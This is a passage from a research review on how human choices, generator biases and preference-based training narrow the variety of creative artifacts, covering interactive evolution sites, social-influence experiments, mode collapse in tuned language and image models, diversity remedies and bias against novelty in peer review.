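Even if a search has all the raters it needs, their choices could narrow it, reducing the variety of artifacts it produces or keeps as it goes on. Narrowing concerns the whole collection, so it can happen even while individual artifacts become more original. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, argue that disputes about whether AI impoverishes culture often confuse the variety of a collection with the originality of individual works. They cite a brainstorming study in which people invented a toy from a brick and a fan. People working alone never had the same idea, but 94% of the ideas people developed with ChatGPT overlapped with someone else's, and nine people independently named their toy the "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

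Human taste is only one possible cause of narrowing. The generator may produce some kinds of artifact more readily than others, whatever people select. A site may keep displaying the same few artifacts, so people rarely choose others. People may also build on whatever is easy to modify, even when they prefer something else. These causes are usually mixed together in a record of people's choices, and separating them requires a comparison in which one is absent.

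### How a 60–40 split eliminates a style

Imagine a population of artifacts divided equally between two styles, A and B. Viewers rate whatever appears on their screens. Any artifact in style A wins the approval of 60% of viewers, any artifact in style B wins 40%, and artifacts reproduce in proportion to their approval. If $p_t$ is B's share of the population in generation $t$, its share in the next generation is

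$$p_{t+1} = \frac{0.4\,p_t}{0.4\,p_t + 0.6\,(1-p_t)}$$

The ratio of B to A shrinks by a third each time, so after $t$ generations it is $(2/3)^t$. A smaller majority gives the same result more slowly:

| Generation | B's share, 60–40 split | B's share, 55–45 split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 45% |
| 5 | 12% | 27% |
| 10 | 2% | 12% |
| 20 | 0.03% | 2% |

In a population of thirty, like Electric Sheep's, a 2% share is less than one animation, so the style has probably died out by the tenth generation, even though two in five viewers still like it.

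This conclusion assumes, among other things, that viewers rate each artifact they see. If 100 viewers instead each cast one vote for their favorite style, B would get 40 votes in every generation, however few artifacts it had left, and its share would stay at 40%.

Another premise is that tastes stay fixed, although Hall and Yaman's raters seemed to welcome novelty. If viewers came to prefer B once it was rare, B would recover.

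The example also assumes that offspring always inherit their parent's style. If 5% of A's offspring switched to B, B would settle at 15% instead of vanishing.

Finally, the two styles compete for a fixed number of places. If people who prefer B can instead branch their own line, and the site keeps both lines, B survives, though it may become a small part of the archive.

Someone who likes B also has to find it and continue it, and finding it gets harder as an archive grows. By 2010, Picbreeder had over 7,500 pictures and showed eight random ones on its front page. An unpopular picture had about a 0.1% chance of being among those eight on any one visit, so it would have taken about 650 visits to give it an even chance of appearing once.

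### Music bred by public vote

In *Evolution of music by public choice*, MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012) let the public breed music in a single shared population. Their program, DarwinTunes, kept 100 eight-second loops of sound. Listeners scored the loops in batches of 20, from "I can't stand it!" to "I love it!" (Imperial College London, *On the origin of music by means of natural selection*). The program paired the top ten in each batch as parents and mixed their musical elements to make 20 new loops, which replaced the whole batch. Over 2,513 generations, 6,931 people took part.

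To check whether the music had improved, the researchers had listeners rate loops from different generations side by side. Appeal rose quickly for about 600 generations and then leveled off, according to Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*. The researchers used the ratings to estimate which combination of clear chords and complex rhythms would appeal most, and the loops had stopped short of that combination.

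MacCallum and colleagues looked for the cause with the Price equation, which splits any change in a population's average into two parts:

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w}$$

Here $z$ is a loop's appeal, $w$ is its number of offspring, and $\Delta z$ is the difference between its offspring's average appeal and its own. Bars denote population averages. The covariance term measures selection and is large when the most appealing loops have the most offspring. The other term measures transmission and is negative when offspring are less appealing than their parents. If the parents are on average 0.3 points more appealing than the population, but their offspring are 0.3 points less appealing than they are, the music stops improving even though listeners are choosing as carefully as before.

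MacCallum and colleagues attribute most of the stall to less faithful transmission from parent loops to their offspring. Mixing two loops may have broken up combinations of sounds that worked well together, and mutations may easily damage the structures that make music pleasant. Changing the program might therefore have raised the plateau even with the same listeners.

A population can stay varied while its average rating stops rising, so a plateau in appeal does not show that the search has narrowed. But the experiment suggests how shared voting can lead a population toward one kind of music. Armand Leroi, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the loops came to sound like electronic dance music, and he suspected that this reflected the kind of people who visited the site. A visitor who preferred slower music could only vote against the trend.

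Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012) object in a published reply, *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution*, that the experiment overstates the role of selection in real culture. DarwinTunes changed the loops at random, so only the listeners could give the music a direction, but people who pass on a song or a story change it in ways that suit them. Claidière and colleagues cite experiments in which participants learned an artificial language from one another in a chain. The languages acquired basic properties of real ones, although nobody selected among them.

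### What generators do when nobody chooses

Claidière and colleagues' objection applies even more strongly to image generators, whose changes are far from random. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) ran a loop with no person in it. An image model drew a picture from a text, a vision-language model described the picture, and the image model drew a new picture from that description. They used novelty search to make 100 starting texts as different as possible, then ran 100 rounds from each text at seven settings of randomness in the descriptions.

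Hintze and colleagues found that the results of all 700 runs fell into just 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors. They call the style "visual elevator music". One run began with a picture of a prime minister studying papers about a peace deal, moved on to people reading in a library, then to a grander library, and ended with a luxurious red room.

The exact number of groups is doubtful, because the same grouping method found between 14 and 20 when applied to each randomness setting separately. Each step of the loop also discards everything the description omits, whereas a person remixing on Artbreeder can work from the image itself. Still, the result shows that images can converge on stock subjects without human taste guiding them. Similar convergence appeared with other combinations of models. The choice of model for describing images explained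 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed from step to step, while the choice of image model explained only 0.2%. In a system that combines people and AI, the AI's contribution to narrowing may therefore come partly from the model that describes the images.

A generator's bias can outweigh human preference. In a variant of the two-style example, 60% of viewers approve of an unusual style and 40% approve of a common one. If the generator turns a share $m$ of the unusual style's offspring into the common style, the unusual style settles at a share of $1 - 3m$ of the population. It holds 70% when $m$ is 10% and disappears once $m$ reaches a third, even though most viewers approve of it.

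### Artbreeder's remix parties

Artbreeder combines a biased generator with human choice, and the images from its daily remix parties are the largest record of how the two interact. In *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*, Youngblood, Nusz and Simon analyzed 130,882 images from 368 of these parties, held over 13 months. They report that the images became simpler and drifted toward shared themes, such as steampunk scenes and alien architecture.

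They turned each image into a list of 1,024 numbers and trained a model on the images from half of the parties to estimate how common any kind of image was. They then used the model to score the images from the other half, treating less probable images as more novel. They measured complexity by counting the segments that another AI model found in each image. Finally, they used a statistical model to estimate how each property affected the others.

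The table shows the estimated effect of raising a property by one standard deviation. For likes and remixes, a coefficient of $b$ means that the expected number is multiplied by $e^b$, so 0.040 means about 4% more. For novelty and complexity, the coefficients are in standard deviations.

| Property | Outcome | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty of an image | Its likes | 0.040 | 0.034 to 0.047 |
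| Novelty of an image | Its remixes | −0.012 | −0.022 to −0.002 |
| Complexity of an image | Its remixes | −0.070 | −0.079 to −0.061 |
| Distance of an image from its parents | Its remixes | 0.040 | 0.031 to 0.049 |
| Number of participants | Novelty | 0.022 | 0.009 to 0.035 |
| Number of participants | Complexity | −0.045 | −0.061 to −0.029 |
| Time | Novelty | −0.010 | −0.016 to −0.004 |
| Steps from the seed image | Novelty | −0.003 | −0.009 to 0.003 |
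| Steps from the seed image | Complexity | 0.009 | 0.002 to 0.016 |

People gave more likes to novel images but remixed them slightly less, which suggests that taste alone does not explain which images they remixed. Complexity discouraged remixing about six times as strongly as novelty did. Youngblood, Nusz and Simon suggest that simple images are easier to modify, much as hip-hop producers often sample plain drum breaks. If they are right, part of the narrowing comes from convenience, and better editing tools might reduce that part.

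The effects are small, however. Images one standard deviation above average in novelty had only about 1% fewer remixes. All the measured properties together explained only 9% of the variation in remixes, compared with 43% for likes. Images that differed more from their parents had slightly more remixes, which doesn't fit a simple preference for the familiar.

Youngblood, Nusz and Simon found that images became less novel, less complex and closer together over time, although the effects are tiny. They say the same happened with depth, the number of steps from the seed, but in their table the effect of depth on novelty is indistinguishable from zero, and complexity rises slightly with depth. This rise undermines their explanation that larger parties produced simpler images because longer lineages gave them more opportunity to simplify.

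"Closer together" refers to the distance between an image and its parents. Smaller steps don't necessarily make a party's images more alike, because many lines of descent can take small steps in different directions. The shared themes come from looking over a map of the images, so the study doesn't directly measure whether the images became less varied.

The parties' rule that a remix should keep some aspect of the original may also have steered people away from very unusual images and limited how far remixes could depart from it. Some users may have chosen themes they expected to be popular. Because every image came from a person working with a generator, Youngblood, Nusz and Simon cannot separate human bias from the generator's.

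Larger parties produced slightly more novelty. Unusual prompts had a much larger effect, with a coefficient of 0.253 on image novelty. Parents that differed from each other also produced more novel images. So people who remixed could add variety through the prompts they wrote and the images they combined, even where their choice of parents tended to reduce it.

### Seeing what other people chose

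A site's display can concentrate attention even if people's tastes stay the same. Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) with 14,341 participants, who could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song, and were randomly divided among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts. About 700 people entered each world in each of two experiments.

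In one experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the other, participants who could see download counts saw a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top. Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song has the same share of downloads and approaches 1 when a single song has them all. In both experiments, inequality was higher in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently, and the ranked column raised it further.

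The winners also varied between worlds. The best songs, judged by people's independent choices, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Someone looking at one world could mistake an accident of early downloads for shared taste. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts later showed participants counts that reversed the songs' true popularity, and for most songs the false popularity became real.

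The comparison between the two layouts is less clean than the comparison between worlds because the layouts ran one after the other with different recruits, 36% of them women in the first and 74% in the second. Rank and download counts also changed together in the ranked column. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (Epstein, Groh and colleagues, 2021) cites a study that separated them and found that position on the screen had twice the effect of information about others' choices. It also cites an experiment with only ten songs that found no social influence, perhaps because participants had time to try every song. Showing people fewer artifacts, or not ordering them by popularity, could therefore weaken the effect.

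The songs in the music market had no descendants, so the market is evidence of concentrated attention but not of narrowing. In an open-ended search, attention determines which artifacts have descendants, so concentrated attention could narrow the search.

Epstein and colleagues came closer to this with a website where people bred and named AI-generated hybrid animals and voted for their favorites. They divided visitors among 16 worlds, half of which displayed earlier votes. Each visitor could choose among the 30 most popular animals in their world and the 30 newest. Social influence again produced a few unpredictable winners, but it also led to local trends that were more diverse and departed from the usual favorites. Fixed popularity lists can thus narrow each community while different communities move apart, provided they stay separate.

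Youngblood and colleagues report that the diversity of opening moves in professional Go peaked in the early 1980s and fell as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. The decline began well before AI could beat the best players, so it reflects a change in who learned from whom rather than the effect of AI.

### When people kept more variety

Picbreeder is the main counterexample to the claim that human choice narrows a search, because its human archive was more varied than most of the archives AI users made in the rerun. Individual users' interests could be narrow, though. Earle and colleagues describe one prolific user, BurnedDirt, who concentrated on basic shapes and patterns of straight lines, while others preferred insects or faces. With branching, these narrow interests could add up to a varied archive. The comparison covers only finished archives, so it doesn't show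 whether the human one became more or less varied as it grew.

In a writing experiment, people working without AI produced the least diverse stories on average. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Shiiku, Marjieh et al., 2025) compared networks of people, AI models or both, whose members selected and rewrote one another's stories. On a measure of how much the stories differed, networks of people averaged 0.823, mixed networks 0.860 and AI networks 0.880. The mixed networks started near the level of the human ones, gained 0.098 over the experiment, and finished as the most diverse.

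Youngblood and colleagues attribute this to the complementary ways AI models and people rewrote stories. The AI models kept little of the stories they received, while people preserved characters and storylines, which gave later versions something to develop. Because every participant both chose a story and rewrote it, the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from choosing.

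## Loss of variety in generators trained on human preferences

In most of the experiments so far, people's choices decided which artifacts survived, and the generator did not change. Developers of image generators and language models also train the generator on human ratings. This can narrow a search before anyone selects anything, because people can't select a kind of picture that the generator no longer makes.

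### How a small score gap takes over

Developers usually train a preference model on the ratings, then use reinforcement learning to raise the generator's average score. To keep the generator close to its original version, they subtract a penalty, which is the KL divergence between the two versions multiplied by a number $\beta$. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, give the result that this training aims for. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of output $x$ and $r(x)$ is its score, the new probability is

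$$p'(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

Suppose a generator makes pictures A and B equally often, and A scores 0.1 higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap means 52.5% of people prefer A. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of A rise by a factor of $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.11, and its share goes from 50% to 52.5%, which matches the share of people who prefer it. With $\beta = 0.02$, the factor is $e^{5}$, or about 148, and A's share becomes 99.3%. That leaves B with 0.7%, although 47.5% of people prefer it.

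B can disappear even when the score is exactly right, so this is not over-optimization. Errors in the score make the problem worse, because with a small $\beta$ an error of 0.1 removes B as surely as a real preference of that size would.

The penalty is also weaker in practice than in the formula. Liu and colleagues point out that training applies it only to outputs the generator still produces. Once the generator stops making B, training has no samples of B from which to detect that B has become too rare.

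### Raters' liking for typical text

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that the score gaps tend to favor whatever the generator already produces most often. They cite psychological research showing that people tend to judge familiar, easily read text as truer and better. They looked for this bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness.

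They collected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. Then they checked whether annotators found an answer more helpful when a base model, meaning a language model before any tuning, gave it a higher probability. They modeled the score as

$$r(x) = r_{\text{true}}(x) + \alpha \ln p(x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness and $\alpha$ measures the liking for typical text. (Their version also has a noise term.) They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's, each with a margin of 0.07. Putting this score into the earlier formula gives

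$$p'(x) \propto p(x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x)/\beta}$$

Suppose the base model writes two equally good stories 60% and 40% of the time. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2 and the more common story's share rises to 69%. If $\alpha$ is ten times $\beta$, the exponent is 11 and the share is 98.9%. A mild preference for conventional answers can therefore determine the output when many answers are equally good, as in fiction.

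The estimate of $\alpha$ may be too high, because two equally correct answers can differ in quality. A clear, well-organized answer may be both more probable and more helpful. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that any part of the bias that is real persists as the preference data grow.

### Similar answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied how varied language models' answers are when a request has many good answers. They took 100 such requests from real users and collected 50 answers per request from each of more than 70 models. They scored the similarity of pairs of answers on a scale where answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2.

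For the 25 models described in detail, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. When the 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

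Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated requests are a poor baseline, since any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They instead compared answers that address the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains.

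Schaeffer and colleagues also labeled the metaphors in 2,150 of the original answers. The river appeared in 90% of the answers and weaving in only 3%, so one metaphor dominated and many others were rare. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, and nobody has a reliable set of human answers to compare these with. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that AI had written most of them.

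Jiang and colleagues compared finished models, so they can't tell whether preference training caused the similarity. They list pretraining data, preference training and contamination among the possible causes.

They also tested the preference models that developers use for training. Twenty-five people rated each answer, and the researchers compared the average rating with the score from each of six leading preference models. The scores and ratings agreed less when answers were of similar quality or when raters disagreed with one another. Some of this drop is expected, because correlations usually fall when the human ratings lie close together. Still, it suggests that small gaps between a preference model's scores are least trustworthy on outputs people disagree about, where a small $\beta$ turns those gaps into near-certainties.

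### What training removed and what was already missing

Researchers can separate the causes of lost variety by comparing copies of one model saved at successive stages of training. The model usually learns to imitate example answers first. Preference training follows, often by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate preference model.

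Zhang and colleagues did this with the Tulu 3 models and a poem-writing task. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three versions of the Olmo 3 model on 15 tasks. Both teams measured how much answers to the same prompt differ in meaning. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained.

| Model | After imitation | After preference training | After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks |
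|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 46% | 24% | not listed |
| Olmo 3 Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | 93% |

In each model that went through both stages, imitation removed more variety than preference training did. Think learned from the answers of only two other models, while Instruct also learned from a broader mix. Instruct therefore kept more variety after imitation, leaving more for preference training to remove. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that imitation can leave a model either less or more varied than the examples, so the choice of examples probably matters a great deal. Part of Instruct's preference data came from a GPT model's judgments, so this is an imperfect test of human taste.

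Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated the comparison with correct answers only, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, so the model's correct answers had become more alike. On one programming test, less than 10% remained.

Stories can't be filtered for correctness. Among 16 stories written from the same prompt, the base model produced the equivalent of 6.9 different kinds, and the finished Think and Instruct models produced about 2.6. An AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but the judge preferred its stories only about half the time.

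The stories also became more varied in wording but more similar in meaning. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) offers a possible reason. Tuning concentrates probability early in an answer, so the first few words may fix the idea, and only its execution then varies.

If the base model never produces an output, $p(x)$ is zero, and the reweighting formula keeps its probability at zero however high the output would score.

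### Image generators tuned on preference scores

Liu and colleagues tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion on the preference models PickScore and HPSv2. They measured variety before and after tuning with the Vendi score, which estimates how many clearly different images a set contains. Because they compared each generator with its own untuned version on the same prompts, tuning is the likely cause of any change.

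| Generator | Preference model | Before tuning | After tuning | After tuning with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | PickScore | 79.0 | 36.9 | 43.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | HPS | 79.0 | 40.8 | 44.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore | 72.7 | 36.2 | 39.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | HPS | 72.7 | 33.8 | 35.7 |

Tuning removed about half the variety, and the KL penalty preserved only a little of it. The untuned generators could also produce some variety that their usual sampling didn't show. A method that changes only how the generator samples images raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's variety score from 79.0 to 83.2, although the resulting images scored lower on both preference models.

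Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether users can still get variety by asking for it. They wrote 3,200 prompts that requested particular faces, styles, layouts or tones, and gave them to the image generator FLUX before and after tuning on HPS. With one common training method, measured style variety fell from 0.179 to 0.044. The tuned generators produced nearly identical faces for prompts that described different people, and did not follow requests for black-and-white pictures. A person steering a search by writing prompts could therefore ask for something unusual and still get the generator's usual style.

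Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to a bias in the preference model, HPS, which gives smooth, glossy images high scores even when the prompt calls for something else.

### Rewarding variety within a group of outputs

The most direct remedy is to reward outputs for differing from others made from the same prompt. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, then multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it. If a model writes four jokes about programming and two of them play on the double meaning of "bug", each bug joke differs from two of the other three, so a quality score of 0.9 becomes 0.6. A joke that differs from all the others keeps its quality score of 0.7 and now ranks above the bug jokes.

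On a benchmark that counts distinct answers, ordinary reinforcement learning reduced an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 5.28 to 2.08. Training with the variety reward instead raised it to 5.49 and beat ordinary training on every quality test, though AI models did the judging. A larger Llama model rose from 2.95 to 4.26 with the variety reward. Before this training, it recommended Amazon four times out of four when asked where to buy a wallet, and afterward it named three different shops. Both models had already been tuned to follow instructions, so these figures don't show how close their variety came to that of a base model.

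In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) report more modest results from adding a similar reward when training models to play characters. One model's answers fell into 3.28 groups of meaning before training, 1.98 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 2.27 with the variety reward. The reward also lowered a measure of general answer quality from 2.81 to 2.60. Keeping the variety reward but replacing the pairwise preferences with ordinary scores raised the number of groups to 7.67, but the models played their characters noticeably worse.

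Liu and colleagues reward each image for its distance from others in its group, and cap the reward so that meaningless images don't receive a large one. They also add noise to the prompt's numerical encoding during training. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 tuned on PickScore, variety measured by DreamSim, which they also used in training, recovered from 0.380 to 0.570, against 0.748 before tuning. The Vendi score, which was not used in training, recovered much less, from 36.9 to 44.9, barely above the 43.7 reached with the KL penalty alone. The tuned images scored much higher on PickScore than those from ordinary training (0.919 against 0.593), so the extra variety did not lower the preference score.

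### Several preference models, or one per person

If each preference model has its own biases, combining several might cancel some of them out. Chen and colleagues tested a limited version of this by combining HPS with CLIP's prompt-matching score. They also tried correcting HPS itself. Adding "realistic" to a prompt lowered the score of a glossy picture, so they trained a vector that shifts the prompt's encoding in a similar way. The first two tuned columns come from the same training method, and the last comes from Chen and colleagues' own.

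| Measure of FLUX's images | Before tuning | HPS alone | HPS and CLIP | Corrected HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of faces (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.391 | 0.276 | 0.251 |
| Variety of styles | 0.179 | 0.044 | 0.133 | 0.253 |
| Variety of layouts | 0.563 | 0.389 | 0.506 | 0.636 |
| Variety of tones | 0.408 | 0.168 | 0.316 | 0.412 |

Adding CLIP recovered much of the variety here, but with another training method it made the images less varied on three of the four measures. CLIP doesn't represent a second group of people with different tastes, so these results are weak evidence about combining real preference models. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining language models may add little variety if the models learned from similar data.

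The corrected score did better than the untuned generator on all four measures, but it addresses only one known bias. Someone would have to find and correct any others.

Jiang and colleagues call for training that adapts to individuals but did not test it. A separate score for each person would protect minority tastes from the majority's. But the same formula applies to a single person's score, so each person's generator would still narrow, and someone with a slight preference for A would see almost nothing else.

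### Asking the model for a spread of answers

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, needs no training. They ask the model for several jokes, for example five, with the probability of each. A request for one joke gets the most typical joke, but this prompt gets a typical distribution of jokes, which they expect to resemble what the base model learned. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 to name US states this way, its probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text, whereas direct requests kept returning states such as California and Texas.

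On the Tulu 3 poems, this method kept variety at about 30% after preference training, compared with 10.8% for direct requests and 45.4% for the base model. The alternatives were therefore still in the trained model, which had only made them less likely. Human raters also noticed the difference. They scored pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | Direct request | Request for a list | List with probabilities |
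|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that Zhang and colleagues' method did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. On simple questions, with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asked for all of them and 77.6% with Zhang and colleagues' original prompt.

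Karouzos and colleagues conclude that prompting and sampling alone can't restore lost variety. Their evidence is that variety didn't return when they made the Think models answer without reasoning first, but they didn't try asking the models for a range of different answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewording requests, for example by telling the model to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. With the strongest rewordings, the share of answers using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, excluding answers the labeling model could not classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, an increase that could be due to chance. The rewording seems to have spread answers more evenly over ideas the models already had, without clearly adding new ones.

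## Human bias against novelty

Even if a generator can still make unusual artifacts, they help a search only if somebody selects them. Researchers have studied whether people pass over new things, mostly by asking them to judge product ideas, grant proposals and journal articles. The results conflict, partly because "bias against novelty" can mean three problems.

### Disliking, misjudging and disagreeing

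Raters may dislike novelty and give a new artifact a lower score than an equally valuable familiar one. Zhang and colleagues estimated a bias of this kind in annotators, who preferred typical text. Raters may also be unable to assess a new artifact, in the extreme case because no one is competent to, so their scores can be too high as easily as too low. Or they may disagree more about new artifacts, even if their average score is fair.

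If $s_{ij}$ is the score that rater $j$ gives artifact $i$, one can write

$$s_{ij} = q_i - b_i + e_i + d_{ij}$$

where $q_i$ is the artifact's real value, $b_i$ is the amount raters mark it down for being new, $e_i$ is an error they all share because none of them can tell what it is worth, and $d_{ij}$ is how far rater $j$ departs from the others. Averaging over more raters makes the $d_{ij}$ cancel out but leaves $b_i$ and $e_i$ unchanged.

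It also matters who the artifact is new to. *Does familiarity with an idea bias its evaluation?* separates an idea's newness to a group from its newness to one person. An idea can be new to a company but familiar to the manager whose team developed it, and the reverse can happen.

### Uncertainty in the laboratory

The best-known evidence that people dislike creative ideas comes from Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2010), in *The Bias Against Creativity*. They suspected that people who feel uncertain turn against such ideas without admitting it, so they used an implicit association test comparing creative words, such as "novel", with practical ones, such as "useful". Participants sort words as fast as they can. Creative words share a key with pleasant words in one round and with unpleasant words in another. Faster sorting in the unpleasant round suggests a negative association with creativity.

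In the first experiment, 28 of 73 participants learned that they might win extra money in a random lottery, which made them uncertain. In the second, 140 students wrote an essay arguing either that every problem has only one correct solution or that it has more than one. They then rated the creativity of a running shoe whose fabric changes thickness to cool the foot. Positive scores in the table mean a bias against creativity.

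| Group | Implicit bias | Shoe's creativity, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| No lottery | −0.23 | not asked |
| Lottery | 0.15 | not asked |
| Essay: more than one solution | −0.16 | 5.76 |
| Essay: only one solution | 0.07 | 5.06 |

When asked directly, all groups expressed about the same attitude to creativity. The uncertain groups differed only on the implicit test and in their rating of the shoe.

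The evidence that implicit bias lowered the ratings is weaker. The single-solution essay lowered the shoe's rating by 0.64 points after adjustments. The drop was 0.56 points once Mueller and colleagues also accounted for implicit bias, so the bias explains only about an eighth of the effect. Participants rated only one idea, so the essay may have made them harsher about ideas in general. They also did not have to accept or reject anything.

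Lee, Chang and Choi (2017), in *Why Reject Creative Ideas?*, tested the same theory with emotions. They showed each of 192 students in South Korea a horror film scene to cause fear, a news report about child abuse to cause anger, or a wedding scene to cause happiness. They expected only fear to make people feel uncertain. The frightened students showed more implicit bias against creativity than the others and rated creative ideas lower, but their stated attitudes did not differ. This supports the role of uncertainty, but without a neutral group the experiment can't show whether fear raised the bias or the other emotions lowered it.

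Other studies suggest a bias toward novelty. In *The innovation bias*, Reis, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people in four experiments to choose between pairs such as a car and a self-driving car. They tracked participants' mouse movements, because a path that bends toward the rejected option suggests some attraction to it. The paths bent toward the innovative option in all four experiments. When the choice was between a car and a carriage, they bent toward the carriage.

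Reis and colleagues note that similar studies of creative ideas found a bias toward the traditional option. They suggest that people feel less uncertain about an innovation that already exists than about an idea, and that moderate departures from the usual attract people. They also cite evidence that the implicit bias is much weaker when people judge their own ideas. If that carries over to open-ended search, someone breeding a line of pictures may tolerate more strangeness than a hired rater who sees one of them for the first time.

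People in groups can also favor novelty. In *Linking the Divergent and Convergent Processes of Collaborative Creativity*, the odds that group members voted for an idea were 1.77 times as high if it was highly novel. The tendency was weakest among experts, who voted for 31% of the highly novel ideas, compared with 38% in groups with little expertise and 40% in mixed groups. However, *Do you see what I see?* (2025) reports that expertise helped people recognize and select novel ideas, while being a decision-maker hindered them. Its evidence on selection includes 11 months of data from a company's idea platform.

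### Grant proposals

Scientific review offers larger samples and experts making real decisions. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment in a medical school's competition for research on endocrine disease. They randomly assigned each of 142 researchers to a group of 15 proposals, out of 150 in total, which gave 2,130 scores from 1 to 10. Evaluators did not know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it.

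To measure novelty, the team had a librarian tag each proposal with standard medical keywords, then calculated the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature. Scores rose with novelty at the low end, and reviewers mainly penalized the most novel fifth of proposals. A linear estimate of a 2.67-point drop from the least to the most novel proposal is therefore misleading for ordinary proposals.

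Proposals that were newer to the field scored lower, but evaluators scored proposals about one point higher when their own research was furthest from the topic than when it was closest. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that experts close to the topic notice more faults.

Scores varied no more for novel proposals than for others, which fits a shared penalty on novelty better than it fits greater disagreement. After adjusting for differences between proposals and between evaluators, individual scores had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. Averaging 14 scores reduces that noise to about 0.45 points, but no amount of averaging reduces a one-point penalty that every evaluator applies.

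Boudreau and colleagues think that evaluators misunderstand ideas outside the established way of thinking. They can't rule out that highly novel proposals really are worse on average, since nobody can observe a proposal's true value. The novelty estimate also uses only a subset of 689 scores, and the researchers could randomly assign evaluators but not novelty.

### Published papers and rejected manuscripts

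Later citations give some indication of which novel work proved useful. *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) tracked citations to 1,056,936 articles published in 2001, and counted an article as novel if it combined earlier knowledge in new ways. Moderately novel articles were more likely to be among the most cited only when the study counted citations over nine years or more. Highly novel articles appeared in journals with an 18% lower Impact Factor, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal's recent articles.

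This delay suggests that readers could not judge the articles well at first, or that other researchers needed time to build on them. Either way, a preference model trained on early reactions would have undervalued them. But the sample contains only published articles, so it can't show how journals treated the novel work they received.

In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) analyzed 20,538 submissions to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 submissions to 47 physics journals, including rejected manuscripts. They scored a manuscript as novel if its reference list contained unusual pairings of journals, and as conventional if most of its pairings were common. A manuscript could score high on both measures.

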